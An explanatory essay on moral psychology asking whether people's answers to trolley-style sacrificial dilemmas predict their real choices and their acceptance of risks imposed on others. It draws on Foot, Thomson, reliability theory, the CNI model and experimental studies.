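# Do answers to moral dilemmas predict which risks people accept for others?

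## Trolley cases, imposed risks and what consistency means

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person, or a few, would prevent greater harm to others. The best known is the trolley problem, which philosophers devised in the 1960s and 1970s and psychologists later made a standard research question. People who answer it report what they think or would do in an imagined emergency. Their answers may not carry over to decisions that really hurt someone, or to decisions about technologies that put strangers at risk.

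Suppose a researcher gives Anna three choices, two of them hypothetical. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and Anna says she would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one. In the second, five volunteers in the next room are about to receive a real electric shock, which is painful but medically safe. Anna can press a button to send the shock to a sixth volunteer instead, but she doesn't. In the third, a government agency is considering a new technology that may kill some people and will probably save more, and Anna says she would approve it.

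There are decent reasons to expect a respondent to answer the trolley, laboratory and agency questions the same way. Each involves a smaller harm to some people and a larger harm to others, so if the number of people harmed should decide the trolley case, it is not obvious why it shouldn't decide the other two. And if willingness to trade one person's harm against another's is a lasting trait, it should show wherever such a trade comes up. Anyone who uses survey answers to plan a policy relies on some connection like this between answers to different questions.

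But the questions differ in several ways. The trolley case involves an imaginary death, while the shock is real but only causes pain. One particular man on the track will certainly die, whereas the technology gives many people a small chance of dying, with no victim identified in advance. Any of these differences might explain why Anna changes her answer, and some might justify the change.

### From the tram to the footbridge

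The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks to take. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared the driver to a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one man's death would save five people. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the idea of framing and executing an innocent man.

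Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one person to help others, and the duty to help is generally less strict than the duty not to injure. Foot offered this as an alternative to the doctrine of double effect, under which people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though they may not aim at it. Her counterexample is a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though no one aims at the sixth patient's death.

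Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and made it harder. She replaced the driver with a passenger, Frank, who can turn the trolley after the driver has died of shock. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Like the judge, he must choose between injuring one person and failing to help five, so Foot's account seems to forbid him to turn the trolley. Thomson assumed that anyone who thinks the driver may turn the trolley would think Frank may too.

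The trolley cases that psychologists now use most closely resemble those in Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch version, a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley from five workmen onto one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. Thomson reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge version thought pushing the man was impermissible, and she assumed that the bystander may throw the switch.

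Thomson's explanation is that the bystander saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, and does so by means that do not in themselves infringe any of that person's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track wrongs nobody if the trolley misses. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, recounts that Thomson later came to deny that the bystander may throw the switch at all. Lillehammer also points out that the trolley problem, as philosophers usually understand it, arises when two cases involve the same harms but most people judge them differently, although it is commonly simplified to a single tragic choice on the tracks.

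Psychologists borrowed two labels for the answers from moral theory. Utilitarianism is the theory that we must always act so as to produce the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally, so choosing the option with less total harm, such as diverting the trolley or pushing the man, is called a utilitarian response. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good, so refusing to cause the harm even though more people suffer as a result is called a deontological response. Someone who gives either response does not necessarily hold the matching theory. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that a real utilitarian would have to sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one, which hardly anyone who diverts a trolley is likely to endorse. He adds that Foot and Thomson both assumed utilitarianism is false and were trying to work out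 the rules against harming people, not to test one theory against the other.

### Judging, choosing, deciding and putting people at risk

Thomson asked whether it is permissible to turn the trolley. The answer is a moral judgement, which is a person's view on whether an act is acceptable or right. The wording of the question matters, because some of the people Thomson asked thought the driver must turn the trolley, while others thought only that he may.

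The researcher instead asked Anna whether she would divert the trolley. Her answer is a hypothetical choice, meaning a statement of what she would do in an imagined case. She might think diverting the trolley is permissible but predict that she would freeze, or think it wrong but admit that she would do it if her brother were among the five.

The button calls for a consequential decision, a choice that the person believes will really affect someone. Anna's decision is still consequential if the experimenter has secretly cut the wires and she does not suspect it, but not if the wires are live and she thinks the setup is fake. No laboratory can stage a choice between real deaths, so experimenters use smaller harms instead, such as electric shocks to mice or people. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) used the destruction of other participants' bonus payments.

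The technology involves risk imposition, which means giving other people a chance of being harmed, whether or not harm follows. Driving to work and licensing a drug with a rare fatal side effect are both examples. Suppose the technology gives each of 100,000 people an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying and saves five lives on average. The expected result is one death and five lives saved, as in the trolley case. But there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do, and no one can name a victim beforehand.

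Risk appeared in the trolley literature from the start, mostly as a complication to set aside. Foot opened her paper with a policy whose deaths are only statistical. We think it all right to raise the level of education in a country, she wrote, even if we can predict from the figures that more people will commit suicide. She also remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and survive. She then ignored this uncertainty so that she could test the doctrine of double effect on cases with certain outcomes. Two of Lillehammer's contributors argue that a chance of harm is itself a kind of harm, but that question belongs to the ethics of risk.

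These distinctions are independent of each other. When Anna tells a survey that she would approve the technology, she is making a hypothetical choice about a risk imposition. An official who signs the licence is making a consequential one. Trolley answers differ from official approvals in both the reality of the choice and the certainty of the harm, so a researcher who compares them cannot tell from this comparison alone which factor explains any difference in the responses.

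### Two tables of a hundred people

Moral answers can be "consistent" across settings in at least three senses. Level consistency means that the same share of people accept the harm or risk in both settings. Rank-order consistency means that the people who are more accepting than others in one setting are also more accepting in the other. Consistency of principle means that one set of moral reasons can support both answers. Level and rank-order consistency can be checked by counting answers, and either can hold without the other.

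Of 100 imaginary people who answer the trolley question and later face the real shock, 60 say they would divert the trolley and 60 divert the shock.

| | Diverts the shock | Leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would divert the trolley | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Would not divert the trolley | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty per cent of people say they would divert the trolley and 60 per cent divert the shock, but a person's trolley answer does not predict whether they will divert the shock. Of the 60 people who would divert the trolley, 36 divert the shock, which is 60 per cent. Of the 40 who would not, 24 divert the shock, which is also 60 per cent. Forty-eight people switch sides, but the totals stay the same because 24 switch in each direction.

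A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. For a table of yes and no answers, the numerator is the product of the two cells where people gave the same answer twice, minus the product of the two cells where they changed their answer. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here the correlation is (36 × 16 − 24 × 24) / √(60 × 40 × 60 × 40) = 0.

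Now suppose that the same 60 people who would divert the trolley all divert the shock, and that 20 more join them.

| | Diverts the shock | Leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would divert the trolley | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Would not divert the trolley | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The levels are now 20 points apart, so using the trolley question to forecast how many people would press the button would give a badly wrong answer. But the ordering has held, since nobody who accepted the imagined sacrifice refused the real one. One way to picture this is that people differ in how willing they are to act, and the real shock makes everyone more willing by the same amount, which is enough to move 20 people from refusing to accepting. The correlation is (60 × 20 − 0 × 20) / √(60 × 40 × 80 × 20), or about 0.61.

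This orderly pattern does not give a correlation of 1 because, with yes and no answers, that would require nobody to change their answer. That is impossible when 60 people accept in one setting and 80 in the other. The highest possible correlation with those totals is 0.61. A difference in how many people accept can therefore lower the correlation even when the ranking is as good as it could be, so it helps to look at the whole table before calling a correlation modest.

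Some studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of an act are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 of 100 people accept in each setting and the two choices are independent, the odds of diverting the shock are 36 to 24 among those who would divert the trolley and 24 to 16 among those who would not. Both equal 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.

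Two kinds of consistency matter here, for different purposes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An agency that wants to know how much of the public would accept a hazard needs acceptance levels to match between dilemmas and risks, or to differ by a known amount that it can correct for. A psychologist who wants to know whether dilemmas measure a real disposition needs people to rank in a similar order on both.

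### What measurement error does to a correlation

The tables treat each answer as a complete measure of the person who gave it, but real answers are noisy. Someone who is torn over the trolley may say yes one day and no another, and someone in a laboratory may press a button because they misread the instructions.

Psychologists describe this noise by its opposite, reliability. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that, in research on differences between people, reliability is the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently. It is calculated by dividing the variation between people by the total variation, which also includes error and changes between sessions. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation is noise, to 1, when none of it is. Hedge and his co-authors stress that reliability falls when people resemble each other, as well as when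 error grows. If 95% of people would throw the switch, the result may be the same in study after study and still be nearly useless for ranking individuals, because they differ so little.

Noise weakens correlations by a predictable amount. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error that is unrelated to anything else. The errors then add nothing to the way the two measures vary together, but they do add to the spread of each measure, and a correlation divides the shared variation by the spreads. The result is the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

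observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose people's true willingness to sacrifice in imagined cases correlates at 0.5 with their true willingness to do so in real ones. A questionnaire with a dozen dilemmas might have a reliability of 0.7, and a single button press might have a reliability of 0.4. The researcher would then observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.26. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a relation that accounts for a quarter of the variation would appear to account for 7 per cent. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.53.

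A weak observed correlation may therefore mean that imagined and real choices have little to do with each other, or that one of the measures is unreliable. The obvious remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the result can be very inaccurate. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* gives a small simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also needs a reliability for each measure, which can't be estimated directly for a decision that each person makes only once. Finally, the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people answer both questions in one sitting and try to look consistent, their errors will be related, and the observed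 correlation may be too high.

Random errors in answers also distort levels. In the earlier table, 60 people would divert the trolley and 80 would divert the shock. If one answer in ten flips at random, the 60 becomes 58 and the 80 becomes 74, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* makes a related point about comparisons between groups, which some researchers had wrongly thought were unaffected by poor reliability.

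### One set of reasons for different answers

Counting Anna's answers cannot settle whether she is consistent in principle. Foot thought it "not inconsistent of us" to let the driver steer towards one man but forbid the judge to kill one. The two answers differ, but the same reasons support both. Someone who throws the switch but refuses to push the man off the footbridge can make the same defence using Thomson's two conditions.

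Anna's refusal to press the button need not be inconsistent, although sending a shock from five people to one has the same structure as turning the trolley. Under Thomson's principle, a person may redirect a threat but doesn't have to, so Anna breaks no rule by declining. She could also say that saving lives justifies such an intervention but sparing people a few seconds of pain does not. Kahane thinks ordinary morality works in much this way, with a rule against harming people that gives way when the harm to be prevented is grave enough.

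The technology is harder for Anna to defend, though her approval of it may have seemed the most natural of her three answers. It creates a new danger rather than redirecting one that was already heading for someone. Foot's hospital gas also creates a new danger, and Foot and Thomson both thought that making the gas would be wrong. If Anna agrees, she needs a further reason to approve the technology, perhaps that the people exposed to it also stand to benefit, or that a small chance of death differs morally from a certain one.

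Matching answers prove as little about consistency as differing ones. Ben answers yes three times, but his reasons contradict each other. He says he diverts the trolley because only the number of deaths counts. Yet he approves the technology because the people near it have agreed to the danger, and without their agreement he would refuse, however many lives it saved.

An obvious worry is that a clever person can invent a distinction to fit any set of answers. Thomson's paper contains two safeguards against this. One is to test the proposed reason on a new case. Many people want to say that the surgeon who cuts up a healthy man to save five patients uses him as a mere means, and that the bystander at the switch does not. Thomson therefore imagined a side track that loops back to the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man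 there, just as the surgeon needs his victim, yet Thomson thought an extra stretch of track could hardly make turning the trolley wrong. Anyone who thinks turning it is wrong in the loop case can keep the distinction.

Her other safeguard is a ban on circular arguments. We cannot say that turning the trolley is permissible because the man on the side track has no right against it, if our only reason for denying him that right is that turning the trolley is permissible. Likewise, if Anna says that the risk from the technology is acceptable because it wrongs nobody, she needs a reason why it wrongs nobody that doesn't assume the risk is acceptable.

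## What an answer to a sacrificial dilemma measures

If Anna's willingness to divert the trolley reflects a general readiness to trade some people's safety for the greater good, her other moral views should reflect it too. For example, she should be more willing than most people to give something up for strangers in distant countries, because the greater good includes them.

### Pushing the man and helping strangers

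Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this premise in four online studies of American adults, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Participants judged dilemmas in which the killing is violent and up close, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, and answered questions about other parts of morality.

In the first study, 194 people answered questions about misconduct at work, such as an underpaid executive padding his expense account by about $3,000 a year. Participants who endorsed more sacrifices were more lenient about such behaviour (correlation 0.25). They also scored higher on primary psychopathy, a questionnaire measure of callousness and selfishness in ordinary people (0.29). But a sincere utilitarian might also think that rules about expenses matter less than most people suppose, so the leniency is weak evidence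 of low concern for others.

The second study measured that concern more directly. Its 283 participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much of it they would give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who endorsed more sacrifices would give slightly less (−0.12), although the relation shrank to −0.07 once the researchers controlled for psychopathy. They were also more likely to agree that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest (0.16). Overall, participants endorsed more sacrifices when the killing would also save their own lives, which should make no difference to an impartial person.

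The third study comes closest to testing the premise. In it, 190 people rated how wrong the sacrifices would be and answered four real-world questions adapted from utilitarian philosophers. The questions were whether well-off Westerners must help people in poor countries, whether greater need abroad should come before lesser need at home, whether we must make sacrifices now to spare future generations from environmental harm, and whether it is wrong not to give money to help poor children. The correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.03. The four questions did measure something, since people who gave more impartial answers also said they would donate more of a hypothetical bonus (a correlation of 0.49).

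With 190 people, a correlation of −0.03 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.11, so the study can't rule out a weak relation. Measurement error could have hidden a slightly stronger relation, but not a strong one. The real-world score had an estimated reliability of 0.64, and if the dilemma score had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.17 under the attenuation formula.

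The earlier studies didn't rule out that a person might want to do the most good but believe that foreign aid doesn't work. In the fourth study, 232 people therefore read seven new stories, which stated that the impartial choice would do more good. One asked about saving a peace negotiator rather than one's own mother. Answers to these stories were again unrelated to answers to the sacrificial dilemmas (−0.04). Participants could also give away part of a real bonus of up to a dollar, and neither set of answers predicted how much they gave. This was a weak test, because the sums were tiny and 41 per cent of people gave nothing.

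These findings are good reason to doubt that people who endorse sacrifice are unusually concerned for everyone's welfare. They are weaker evidence that trolley answers don't help predict which risks people accept for others, because none of the four real-world questions asks whether to endanger some people to protect others. In the third study's questions about harm, people who endorsed sacrifices were somewhat more accepting of painful experiments on animals (the correlation is 0.28 in the text and 0.22 in the table), but not of torture. There may be a narrower link between trolley answers and acceptance of other harms that people justify by their benefits.

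### Two traits inside one theory

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues explained the lack of a link by distinguishing two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. It permits us to harm or even kill innocent people when this produces more good, which they call instrumental harm. It also demands what they call impartial beneficence, which is counting everyone's welfare equally, including our own, and could mean giving away much of our income. In utilitarian theory, the permission to harm follows from impartial beneficence, but a person who has never studied the theory can accept either without the other.

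To measure the two separately, they built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks how far people agree with nine statements. Four concern instrumental harm. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* includes one of these, that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more people are saved overall. The other five concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to sacrifice one's own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life in an emergency.

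The two halves of the scale were independent in the general population. People with more empathy and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Psychopathy was associated with higher scores on instrumental harm, and religiosity with higher scores on impartial beneficence. Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely correlated, perhaps because philosophers know the theory that connects them.

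An answer to the footbridge dilemma therefore measures, at most, a person's attitude toward instrumental harm. It doesn't show whether someone who would push the man would accept a danger to herself for the sake of strangers, or whether she thinks a death abroad matters as much as one at home.

### Splitting one answer into three

Even as a measure of attitudes to harm, a trolley answer is ambiguous. Gawronski and Ng point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) that a person may agree to sacrifice one to save five because she cares a lot about the five or because she cares little about the rule against killing. A person who says no may respect that rule, or may just dislike getting involved.

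People may say yes to a sacrificial dilemma because they care about outcomes or because harm doesn't trouble them. Process dissociation, a method that psychologists borrowed from memory research, separates these reasons by adding dilemmas in which the harmful act does no good overall. Someone who cares about outcomes will accept the harm only when it saves more people, whereas someone untroubled by harm will accept it in both cases. The method produces one score for utilitarian tendencies and another for deontological ones. But the harmful option is always an action, so the deontological score still mixes respect for the rule against harm with reluctance to act.

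The CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model separates these by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm calls for action. In one dilemma, you run a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. You can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug, but she has an immune deficiency and the drug will kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it only causes severe stomach cramps. In two further versions the norm calls for action, because the student will die of the virus unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which may spread the virus. Again, the virus is either deadly to others or merely unpleasant.

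The model treats each response as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, consequences decide it. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. The chance of acting in the version that resembles a trolley problem, where killing one person saves more, is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

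Suppose Clara has C = 0.6, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, and Dan has C = 0, N = 0.1 and I = 0.2. Each answers many dilemmas of all four kinds.

| Version of the dilemma | Clara acts | Dan acts |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug; the virus kills others | 72% | 72% |
| Give the fatal drug; the virus causes cramps | 12% | 72% |
| Send the student home; the virus causes cramps | 88% | 82% |
| Send the student home; the virus kills others | 28% | 82% |

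Clara chooses to kill the student to save lives but almost never to prevent cramps. Dan, who usually does whatever the question proposes, chooses to kill the student equally often for either reason. They would score as equally utilitarian in a study that used only trolley-like dilemmas.

The model calculates the three scores from the table. Making the virus deadly raises Clara's rate of giving the drug from 12 to 72 per cent, so her C is 0.6. N comes from the two versions in which acting does more harm than good. Clara acts in 12 per cent of cases when the norm forbids it and 28 per cent when the norm requires it, a difference of 16 points. Consequences do not determine the other 40 per cent of her responses, so her N is 16/40, or 0.4. The remaining responses give I. Process dissociation would use only the first two rows and give Clara a deontological score of 0.7. Someone with no regard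 for the norm could get the same score by avoiding action 70 per cent of the time.

There are real people like Dan. Many studies have found that people high in psychopathy give more utilitarian responses to trolley problems. When Gawronski and Ng combined the CNI studies, psychopathy correlated at −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.16 with preference for inaction and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences. So these people seem to care less than others about the greater good and much less about norms.

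The Oxford scale shows a similar pattern. Agreement with instrumental harm correlated negatively with sensitivity to norms (−0.44) but did not correlate reliably with sensitivity to consequences (0.06). Impartial beneficence did not correlate reliably with sensitivity to consequences either, but it was associated with a slightly weaker preference for inaction (−0.14). Gawronski and Ng take this association as evidence against the claim that impartial concern is unrelated to dilemma answers.

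Some critics object that participants often disagree with the researchers about which options follow a norm or produce more good. Gawronski and Ng reply that the scores describe patterns of answers, not conscious thoughts. That is fair, but it means a high C shows only that a person's answers follow the stated harms and benefits, whatever her reasons are.

### Lying about coin flips

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2022), in *Prediction of dishonest behavior using the CNI model of moral dilemma judgment*, tested whether the scores predict actual behaviour. The study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before data collection. American participants answered CNI dilemmas and also predicted 70 simulated coin flips, with a reward for correct predictions. They could lie about the result each time, and no single lie was detectable. However, an honest person would get about 35 right and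 would reach 45 only about 1 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, with 273 people, the researchers promised $50 to each of the three best performers. In the second, with 270, they promised 10 cents for every correct prediction to a charity the participant chose. They expected people with low sensitivity to norms to cheat more in both experiments, and people with high sensitivity to consequences to cheat more for charity.

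Both experiments supported only the expectation about norms. Respect for norms in life-and-death dilemmas seems to be part of a broader disposition that also covers lying. The failure of the other expectation is harder to interpret because the consequences were so small. Someone who claimed to be right on every flip would raise only about $3.50 more than an honest participant, and a person who cares about outcomes could reasonably think that wasn't worth 35 lies.

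The experiments used many dilemmas and 70 flips, which makes their measures much less noisy than those in studies that compare one trolley answer with one real choice. In a separate study that tested people twice, a month apart, scores for consequences and norms were quite stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but the correlation for inaction was only 0.41.

### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known explanation of why people answer dilemmas as they do. It holds that the thought of personally harming someone provokes a fast emotional reaction against it, while a slower, more effortful process weighs harms and benefits. In the footbridge case the two conflict, and a person endorses pushing the man only if the slow process overrides the emotional reaction. Greene and his colleagues reported in 2001 that brain regions associated with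 emotion were more active when people considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than "impersonal" ones like the switch. People also took longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it.

If this account is right, a policy question about statistical deaths should provoke less emotion than the footbridge dilemma, because it involves no pushing. People who refuse to push might therefore readily accept the policy.

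Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that much of the support for the theory is circular. Researchers label the choice to act "utilitarian" and then treat it as evidence of utilitarian reasoning. This inference holds only if people use just the kinds of reasoning the theory describes, each kind always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. If half the participants pull the lever, that half may be reasoning as utilitarians, or all the participants may be guessing.

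Quinlan and Cohen also find the evidence itself weak. The 2001 scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. The difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the harmful act, and it disappeared when other researchers removed them. Kahane gives an example from the original set, in which people judged whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect. No moral theory recommends that, so a quick no is not evidence about deontology. In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. Of those who ended up endorsing the sacrifice, 87.5 per cent had endorsed it immediately. We would expect a lower share if a slow process had to overrule a fast one.

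Other results are more mixed. In one of Greene's experiments, participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. As the theory predicts, the distraction slowed their utilitarian responses but not their deontological ones. However, it didn't make utilitarian responses less common. A later study of more than 1,400 people found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people endorsed sacrifice. In Gawronski and Ng's combined results, people who reflect more are slightly more sensitive to consequences (0.08), which fits the theory, but they are also more sensitive to norms (0.12), which the theory does not explain.

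Quinlan and Cohen also criticize process dissociation and the CNI model for making no allowance for a person who reasons about consequences but makes a mistake. They are partly right. If Clara gives the opposite of her intended answer one time in ten, her first two rates become 68 and 20 per cent, and her C in the CNI model falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Her mistakes would make her seem to care less about outcomes than she does. But such mistakes can't explain the difference between her and Dan, whose answers don't respond to outcomes at all.

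Defenders of the dilemmas have a different answer to the complaint that they predict behaviour badly. Quinlan and Cohen recount that, in reply to an experiment with live mice, these defenders argued that it is more useful to ask when people reason in a particular way than who does. On this view, a dilemma is like an optical illusion, which can reveal how vision works without resembling anything we normally look at. This is a reasonable defence of the dilemmas as laboratory tools, but it doesn't support using them to forecast individual decisions.

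### Are the dilemmas too unrealistic?

In 2014 the psychologist Christopher Bauman and his colleagues argued that trolley problems amuse people instead of sobering them, don't resemble the moral situations people meet in life, and may not engage the same mental processes as those situations. If so, even a perfectly reliable trolley score might predict little else.

One reply is to write more realistic dilemmas. The CNI set draws on real controversies, such as the argument in 2014 over whether to bring Kent Brantly, an American doctor with Ebola, home from Liberia. Among 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences, measured with these dilemmas, was more strongly related to answers to the switch trolley problem than to the footbridge one, and the reverse was true of sensitivity to norms. Trolley problems therefore capture at least part of what the realistic dilemmas capture, but this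 doesn't show that either kind predicts conduct. Gawronski and Ng also point out that realism alone doesn't remove the ambiguity in a yes or no, so a believable hospital story could still fail to distinguish Clara from Dan.

Another reply is that artificial cases give researchers control, which is why Foot ignored the chance that the man on the track might escape. But participants may consider such chances, and someone may refuse to push the man off the footbridge only because they think he wouldn't stop the trolley.

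### Which components should carry over to risk

None of these studies compared people's CNI scores with their approval of a real hazard, so any forecast has to rest on what each score measures. Sensitivity to consequences is the most likely to carry over to decisions about hazards, because almost all of them depend on how many people are harmed and helped. It will probably be weaker there, because in four experiments with 1,100 British participants in total, people became less sensitive to consequences when the dilemmas described what "might" happen instead of what "will" happen. Their sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction did not reliably change. However, "might" is vague, and people may respond differently to a stated risk of 1 in 100,000.

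Sensitivity to norms should carry over less directly to decisions about risk. The norm in a CNI dilemma usually protects a particular person from immediate harm, such as the student who would die from the drug. A small risk spread across a city doesn't single anyone out for immediate harm, so people who would never give the student the drug may see no rule against imposing that risk. Other norms could still apply. Sensitivity to norms also predicted honesty about coin flips, so it might predict who objects when a company hides a hazard or exposes people to it without their consent.

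A preference for inaction should make people reluctant to approve a new technology, but equally reluctant to ban one already in use, so it shouldn't make them averse to risk in general. Trolley answers don't measure impartial beneficence, which may matter a great deal when the people in danger live far away or haven't been born yet.

If an agency asks Clara and Dan about a technology that is expected to save more people than it kills, both will probably approve. If new estimates then show that it will kill more people than it saves, only Clara is likely to change her mind. An agency that asked only once would record the same tolerance for risk for both of them.

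## Calling an act acceptable and choosing to do it

An agency's survey results depend on whether it asks people if an act is acceptable or if they would do it. A person can truthfully call an act acceptable and say she wouldn't do it. Suppose the man on the side track is Clara's son. She may think it acceptable to divert the trolley, because otherwise five other families will lose someone, but refuse to do it herself. Her refusal is consistent with her own standards, since an acceptable act need not be a duty.

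People may also admit that they would do something they think is wrong. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge while thinking it wrong may have calmly decided that other things matter more to him than doing right. In that case he isn't showing weakness of will, or akrasia, which philosophers define as acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

The question "Would you do it?" is also ambiguous. Some people guess how they would behave in a panic, while others say what they would choose now, with time to think. A wrong guess about their behaviour wouldn't make their moral judgement wrong.

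### Two questions about the same sacrifice

In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 24 written cases each. Fifteen were sacrificial dilemmas, and nine had no moral content, such as whether to repair an old television or buy a new one for the same price. After each case, participants answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to…?" and then to "Would you…?"

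In the cases without moral content, participants gave the sensible answer 89 per cent of the time to both questions, so they weren't just more inclined to say yes to the second. In the dilemmas, they called the sacrifice acceptable 43 per cent of the time and said they would carry it out 51 per cent of the time. So in at least 8 per cent of cases, a participant was willing to do something they had just called unacceptable. The true figure is probably higher, because some people called the sacrifice acceptable but said they wouldn't carry it out, which narrows the gap between the totals.

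Each participant belonged to one of eight groups of 30. Four groups read versions that differed in how close the participant was to the person who would die.

| Person sacrificed | Acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| More distant relative, such as a cousin | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Someone with no close tie, such as the baker | 50% | 58% |

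From the first row of the table to the last, acceptance rises by 12 points and willingness to act by 28. With each step down the table, the odds of a utilitarian judgement rose by a factor of 1.17 and the odds of a utilitarian choice by a factor of 1.49. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a close relative than to call the sacrifice acceptable, but more willing to sacrifice the baker than to call that acceptable. They seem to have given their tie to the victim more weight when choosing than when judging. If the second question had only made everyone a little readier to act, willingness would be higher than acceptance in every row.

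The other four groups read versions that differed in how many people the sacrifice would save. In the paper's results, this number affected both answers, although the abstract reports that it affected neither. As the number rose from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands, acceptance rose from 35 to 50 per cent and willingness to act from 47 to 63 per cent. Each step up multiplied the odds of accepting the sacrifice, and the odds of being willing to make it, by 1.19. The number saved did not reliably change the gap between judgement and choice.

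An experiment in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* produced the same overall gap, with scores averaging 3.97 for choice and 3.47 for judgement. Participants were more willing to act when the action described was plausible, but plausibility did not reliably change their judgements.

Tassy and colleagues suggest that people judge from a detached standpoint and choose from their own, using partly different mental processes. The detached standpoint would explain why a relative's death counts for less in judgement. But yes and no answers can't establish two processes, because a single process could give both patterns if the question about choice made people think of things that the question about acceptability didn't, such as grief or blame. People do expect to feel bad after a sacrifice. In *Will I Regret It?* (2016), Pletti, Lotto and colleagues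 asked participants to rate how they would feel after each option. Participants generally reported stronger emotions for sacrificing one person than for letting several die, except for anger and regret.

### Wrong, but they would do it

*It's immoral, but I'd do it!* (Pletti, Lotto, Buodo and Sarlo, 2017) compared 26 people who scored high on primary psychopathy, a measure of callousness in ordinary people, with 25 who scored low. The two groups did not differ in their moral judgements, but the high scorers were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others. In everyday situations, they were also more likely to pursue a personal advantage when it would harm someone, but not when it would harm nobody. They found deciding in these harmful cases less unpleasant than the low scorers did.

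The callous participants were more willing than the others to break their own standards, though those standards did not seem laxer. With only 51 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in judgement. Still, the result suggests that the link between psychopathy and utilitarian responses may be stronger when researchers ask what people would do than when they ask what is right.

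### Meals at a Ugandan orphanage

Tassy's and Pletti's participants only imagined acting. In *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (2015), Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman asked for both judgements and real decisions. They summarise the experiment in a later commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Participants watched an animation of a threat moving towards five children at a Ugandan orphanage, each of whom would lose a meal already set aside for them. In the switch version, participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. In the footbridge version, they could save the five meals by dragging a photo of the single child into the threat's path.

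Significantly more participants thought it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photo, which is the usual finding for imagined deaths. But the shares who clicked and who dragged did not differ significantly. They may still have differed, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. In an earlier experiment with the switch version, 80 per cent of British participants and 49 per cent of Chinese participants clicked.

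Actions differed significantly from judgements of permissibility, but they were related to participants' views on whether the act was right. Permissibility judgements would therefore have been a poor forecast of how many people acted, although views about rightness still helped to identify who did.

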